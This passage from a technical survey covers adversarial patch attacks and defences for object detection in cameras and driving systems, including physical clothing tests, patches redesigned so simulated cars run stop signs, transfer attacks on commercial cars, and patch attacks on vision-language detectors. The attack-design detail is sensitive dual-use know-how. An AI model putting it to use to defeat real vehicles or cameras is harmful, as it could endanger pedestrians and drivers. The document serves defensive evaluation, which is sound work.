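The ASD paper's physical test used recordings that the developers of the AdvTexture and AdvCaT attacks had already made. For each attack, the researchers took 32 frames from each of six videos, with three actors indoors and three outdoors. All the clothes targeted the undefended Faster R-CNN. The table gives AP@0.5 for some of the defences, so higher is better.

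| Defence | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT clothes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 5.94% |
| LGS | 0.44% | 98.83% |
| SAC | 60.80% | 5.94% |
| NAPGuard | 12.96% | 4.62% |
| Jedi | 80.36% | 92.85% |
| ASD | 85.94% | 18.95% |
| ASD+AT | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| AT | 99.01% | 100.00% |

Zhang, Chang and colleagues conclude that ASD+AT also works in the physical world, but adversarial training alone scored 99.01% and 100.00%, which left almost nothing for ASD to improve. They describe non-adaptive attacks as weaker but more realistic. That may be fair for someone who buys a shirt with a published pattern. In the clothing study, however, non-adaptive attacks succeeded only 5.47% of the time against adversarial training, and clothes designed to defeat it raised that figure to 76.56%.

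The performance of the unaided defences depended so much on the garment that a camera trial with only one could have ranked them in almost any order. LGS was useless against one set of clothes and nearly perfect against the other, while ASD alone did well only against the first. SAC had no effect on any of the Tsinghua outfits but recovered many detections with the AdvTexture clothes. Jedi did badly on all four Tsinghua outfits but well on both sets here.

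Printing an attack does not always weaken it much. In the ASD paper's digital tests, AdvTexture and AdvCaT reduced the undefended detector's AP to 0.21% and 0.32%. Filmed clothes made with these patterns reduced it to 0.23% and 5.94%.

Filming new actors in clothes optimised against ASD+AT would test the combined defence more strongly. The camouflage-like AdvCaT would be a good first choice, because it was the most effective of the adaptive digital attacks on ASD+AT with Faster R-CNN.

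## Testing the whole deployed system

Most camera trials score each frame separately, but few products act on a single frame. Other software links the detector's boxes over time, combines them with data from other sensors and applies thresholds before raising an alarm or braking a car. A patch that hides a person in most frames may therefore fail to get them past a security camera, and a patch that creates a false object in only a few frames may be enough to stop a car. An evaluator has to run the complete system and score its final action.

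### From frames to decisions

Suppose a security system raises an alarm when the detector finds a person in at least 3 of 10 consecutive frames. A patch hides its wearer in 60% of frames, so the detector finds them in 40%. If the frames were independent, the chance of two detections or fewer would be

0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ = 0.17

The attacker's success falls from 60% per frame to 17% per window of ten frames. A patch that works in 90% of frames succeeds in 93% of windows, so the rule slightly helps a strong attack. But someone wearing that patch who takes 10 seconds to cross the view of a camera running at 30 frames a second passes through 30 separate windows, and the chance of evading the alarm in all of them is 0.93³⁰, or about 11%.

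Neighbouring frames tend to give the same result, as in the clothing trial, so they should not be treated as independent. If the 60% patch works in every frame of some windows and in no frame of the others, it succeeds in 60% of windows, not 17%. The evaluator should therefore run recorded video through the real alarm rule instead of calculating the result from a per-frame average.

Driving software often uses a tracker, which starts a track after H consecutive detections of an object and deletes it after R consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu's Apollo driving software, and R = 40 for a research system. If a patch hides a person in 90% of frames, independently in each frame, the detector has a 53% chance of missing them in all of the next six frames and a 1.5% chance of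 missing them in all of the next 40. Hiding the person is easier if the patch already works when they first come into view, because it then only has to prevent four detections in a row.

### Stop signs and a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop signs carrying published hiding attacks and filmed them from a traffic lane at distances of 4 to 45 m. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range, then used those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and vehicle controls. The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over distance. At the tested speeds where the car stopped for a clean sign, none of the five made it cross the stop line.

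The attacks mostly worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and under one attack YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. The researchers then optimised new patches for distances from the braking distance out to the furthest point at which the detector can find an unpatched sign. They also sampled sign sizes as they would appear from a moving car, with small sizes much more common than large ones. The table shows one attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, when the car needs about 20 m to stop.

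| Measurement | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the sign hidden, 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| Frames with the sign hidden, 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| Frames with the sign hidden, 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |
| Average over all distances | 41.0% | 62.3% |
| Runs in which the car crossed the stop line | 0% | 100% |

The average rose by only 21 points, while violations went from occurring in no runs to occurring in every run. An evaluator who tested only patches made for single frames would have concluded that the system was safe.

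Even the original attack caused violations in an average of 18% of runs when Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the tracker's settings and the braking strength. An existing adversarial T-shirt pattern caused collisions with simulated pedestrians in 47% of runs. With YOLOv5, the collision rate rose from 0% at 25 mph to 60% at 35 mph, probably because a faster car has to start braking further away, where the pattern hid people more often.

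The simulator also treated misses as independent, dropping detections at random at the measured rate within each distance range. Real misses tend to come in runs, and trackers delete a track after a run of misses, so the simulation may have understated the attacks' effect. Replaying the filmed detections in their original order would avoid this.

### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test on commercial products, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, and call them C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises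 both.

The researchers rebuilt three published hiding attacks, making each pattern once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN. These were transfer attacks, since nobody outside the companies knows which detection models the cars use. The researchers drove each car past the printed signs three times on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

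The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The other two combinations hid the stop sign from C2 every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its developers' own test but fooled none of these four cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reported consistent success against a single commercial car, and such a result may not apply to other car models.

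Three runs per combination are too few for a precise estimate. No successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, by the formula used earlier for the roof decals. The low speed may also have favoured the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m before a sign, but at 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds and has far fewer chances to detect the sign.

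### How memory of a sign changes the result

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some of the cars store a sign once they have detected it. They showed a sign to a parked car for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there after 60 seconds, while C1 did not respond after only 20.

With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach, because a single period of detection is enough to store the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach has m periods long enough to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability x. If the periods are independent, the success rates for the whole approach are

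hiding = xᵐ

appearing = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%. The researchers applied a version of these formulas to attacks on detectors whose parameters the attacker knew. The success rate of one hiding attack fell from an average of 87.1% per frame to 45.1% for the whole approach. The matching appearing attack had a success rate of 87.6% for the whole approach, although its per-frame rate was only about a third of the hiding attack's.

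The formulas also imply that a defence must block an appearing attack more reliably in each period than a hiding attack. With five periods, a defence that reduces a hiding attack's success rate from 90% to 60% per period reduces the attack's overall success rate from 59% to 8%. But a defence that blocks an appearing attack in 90% of periods still lets it succeed in 41% of approaches. These figures again assume independence, and they treat the share of frames in which an attack works as the chance that it works for a whole period.

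Memory probably explains only part of the cars' resistance, because C1 resisted every attack without lasting memory, and C2, the only car fooled, kept stop signs in memory. Differences between the companies' detectors and the surrogate models used to design the patterns may matter as much.

### Newer system tests and other safety mechanisms

A test that uses a driving simulator may still evaluate only the detector, not the whole system. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both CARLA and printed patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, but scored only the detector's output. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) put adversarial T-shirts on simulated pedestrians and judged the attack by whether the car stopped.

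In a closed-loop test, which is more demanding, the vehicle's movements change what its camera sees next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for running such tests on real hardware, because errors in one component may never affect the vehicle's behaviour. *Beyond Crash* (2026) ran one on a physical vehicle platform programmed to drive straight. Patches on a phone screen steered it left, straight or right as intended in every run in two environments. A screen can change its pattern during the drive, so this result does not carry over to a fixed printed patch.

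Some newer systems have no separate object detector to test. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that choose a path directly from camera images. Faint noise added to the front camera's image caused collisions in 25.8% to 50.7% of simulated scenarios. The study also includes simulated patches, but no printed ones. No planner had a separate safety check on its chosen path, so the results don't show how many collisions emergency braking would have prevented.

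In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested such mechanisms in simulation with OpenPilot, a system that drivers can add to many cars. They altered its estimates of the distance to the car ahead, the required steering or both, by amounts taken from earlier patch studies, rather than showing it patches. Every attacked run ended in an accident when no safety mechanism was active. The table gives the share of accidents that different mechanisms prevented.

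| Active mechanisms | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking using the attacked data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking using an independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Simulated driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, command limits and independent braking | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

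Emergency braking with an independent sensor was fully effective against false distances but much less effective against false steering. Adding mechanisms could also make the system less safe. Under the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but all three mechanisms together prevented only 51.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking overriding the driver. Their figures suggest that the command limits, which block strong acceleration or braking, were more to blame, because adding only those limits reduced the share of accidents prevented to 38.33%.

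Control runs without an attack are also important when testing the whole system. OpenPilot had accidents in 12 of 120 such runs, 10 of them in a scenario where the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

These studies test attacks and general safety mechanisms, but no one seems to have published a test of a dedicated patch defence, such as NutNet or Adversarial Spectrum Defense, inside a commercial product or a complete driving system.

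### Running time

A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, SAC was the fastest defence at about 44 milliseconds per image, and NutNet took about 71, so neither would keep up with every frame on the same hardware. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image.

Small embedded computers are slower still. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed for these devices, which runs on the main processor while the detector uses the graphics processor. The defence divides the image into windows, looks for those with unusual statistics and removes some of their detail. The table gives its time per image for person detection on INRIA, and the number of frames that a camera running at 30 frames per second would record in that time.

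| Device | Time per image | Frames recorded meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.326 s | 10 |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin | 0.782 s | 23 |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | 1.384 s | 42 |

The developers describe these times as feasible for real-time use, which is true only for a system that can wait about a second. They suggest processing two to four images at once. Even if four images took no longer than one, the Orin would handle about five images a second, and each result would still arrive 0.78 seconds late. A car at 30 mph travels more than 10 m in that time.

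PatchBlock is nevertheless faster than some alternatives. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that it takes 0.317 seconds per image, compared with 1.133 for Jedi, and uses about a third as much energy. But 0.317 seconds matches PatchBlock's time for classifying small images on the Orin Nano, and person detection on that device took more than four times as long.

PatchBlock's accuracy results need more support. It raised AP on INRIA from 14.28% to 92.86% against the patch by Thys and colleagues, but those percentages match 2/14 and 13/14, so the test set may have been very small. In the stated threat model, the attacker knows about the defence, yet the tests used only standard published attacks, none of them adapted to PatchBlock.

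A slow defence may still be useful in a system with memory or a tracker. If a person is in view for 10 seconds, PatchBlock on the Orin Nano can process seven frames, and detecting the person in one or two may be enough. The evaluator should measure the defence's speed on the target device with the detector running, and record the slowest frames as well as the average.

### False alarms

Some defences raise an alarm when they find a patch. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a camera runs continuously. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame gives 108 false alarms an hour, or 2,592 a day.

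Requiring 3 alarms in 10 frames may remove few false alarms, because a patterned coat or a poster that triggers the defence once will probably trigger it again in the next frame. The 108 false alarms might all come from one coat in view for 3.6 seconds, and the rule would not remove them. The rule would work much better if false alarms were independent. The chance of three in one window would then be about 120 × 0.001³, or 0.00000012, and with 10,800 separate windows an hour, the system would raise one false alarm roughly every 32 days.

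It is more useful to report false alarms as separate incidents per hour of ordinary video than as a percentage of frames. The video should cover whole days at the actual site, including changes of light, crowds and any permanent posters. Even one false alarm an hour means about 720 a month. If real attacks occur once a month, staff may stop checking the alarms. If the system responds automatically, a false alarm may cause an accident, such as a collision when a car brakes unnecessarily.

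### Vision-language models as detectors

Some newer systems replace the detector with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written request and returns a box's coordinates as text. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared five small vision-language models with six detectors, three of which also accept written descriptions. They optimised a separate patch for each model, using full knowledge of its parameters. To control for obstruction, they counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size.

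The most vulnerable vision-language models failed about as often as many of the detectors, but their failures varied. A model might return no box, a box around the patch, or a box somewhere else. The table gives each kind of failure as a share of the counted images, for ordinary photographs and for street scenes from the Waymo dataset, which was not used to make the patches.

| Model | Photos: no box | Photos: on patch | Photos: elsewhere | Streets: no box | Streets: on patch | Streets: elsewhere |
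|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26s (detector) | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 29.5% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 38.8% |

The output format accounts for much of the difference on ordinary photographs. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 start each box with a special symbol, and an attack that makes this symbol unlikely removes the box. Qwen3-VL writes coordinates as ordinary text and returned a box in every attacked image, so the attack could only move it. In street scenes, however, InternVL3 mostly returned misplaced boxes, so the format doesn't explain everything. Even when there was no patch, InternVL3 found only 27.6% of the people in these scenes, so its street results come from 305 of the 999 images.

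Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because later software can detect that the model returned nothing. This holds only if the software has other evidence that a person is there, since an empty result is also correct for an empty street. A tracker might detect either failure, because a missing box could end a track suddenly and a misplaced one could appear as a jump across the image. The study tested single images, so it doesn't show how often a tracker would detect these failures.

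The wording of the prompt can also affect how often a model fails on patched images, so changing the prompt changes the system under test. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed on 9.2% of images when given the wording used to make the patch and on 42.7% when given another.

The researchers pasted every patch into the images and never printed one, so the study does not measure whether these attacks work in front of a camera.

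### What to monitor and retest

The same study shows why testing a changed detector with old patches is not enough. Some of its photographs showed people in adversarial T-shirts made for earlier detectors. The T-shirts had no effect on the new models, which found at least 95% of the wearers. But when the researchers added patches optimised for YOLO26s to the test photographs from this set, YOLO26s missed everyone it had found behind the grey patch.

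Other changes can invalidate a result too, and some need less work to check.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lens, resolution or compression | Cues that depend on fine detail; the false-alarm rate | Ordinary video and printed patches, filmed with the new settings |
| Detector or prompt | Resistance measured on the old model | New patches optimised against the new detector and the defence |
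| Defence, its training data or thresholds | Adaptive results, clean performance and running time | All three, with a new adaptive attack |
| Tracker, sign memory or alarm rule | The link between frame results and system results | Stored recordings in their original order, then attacks designed for the new rule |
| Processor or other software on the device | The number of frames the defence can process | Running time under full load, including dropped frames |

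Between tests, the operator can log how often the defence alters an image, how much of the image it removes, how long it takes and how often tracks break. A sudden rise in masking may be due to an attack, a new poster or a dirty lens. The system should keep a short buffer of original frames, because masking removes the evidence needed to tell these causes apart.

A log with no alerts does not prove that the defence works. SAC and NAPGuard apparently changed nothing in the clothing trial, and a defence that had stopped running would produce the same result. The operator can check that the defence still works by regularly placing a known printed patch in front of the camera when a missed detection would do no harm.
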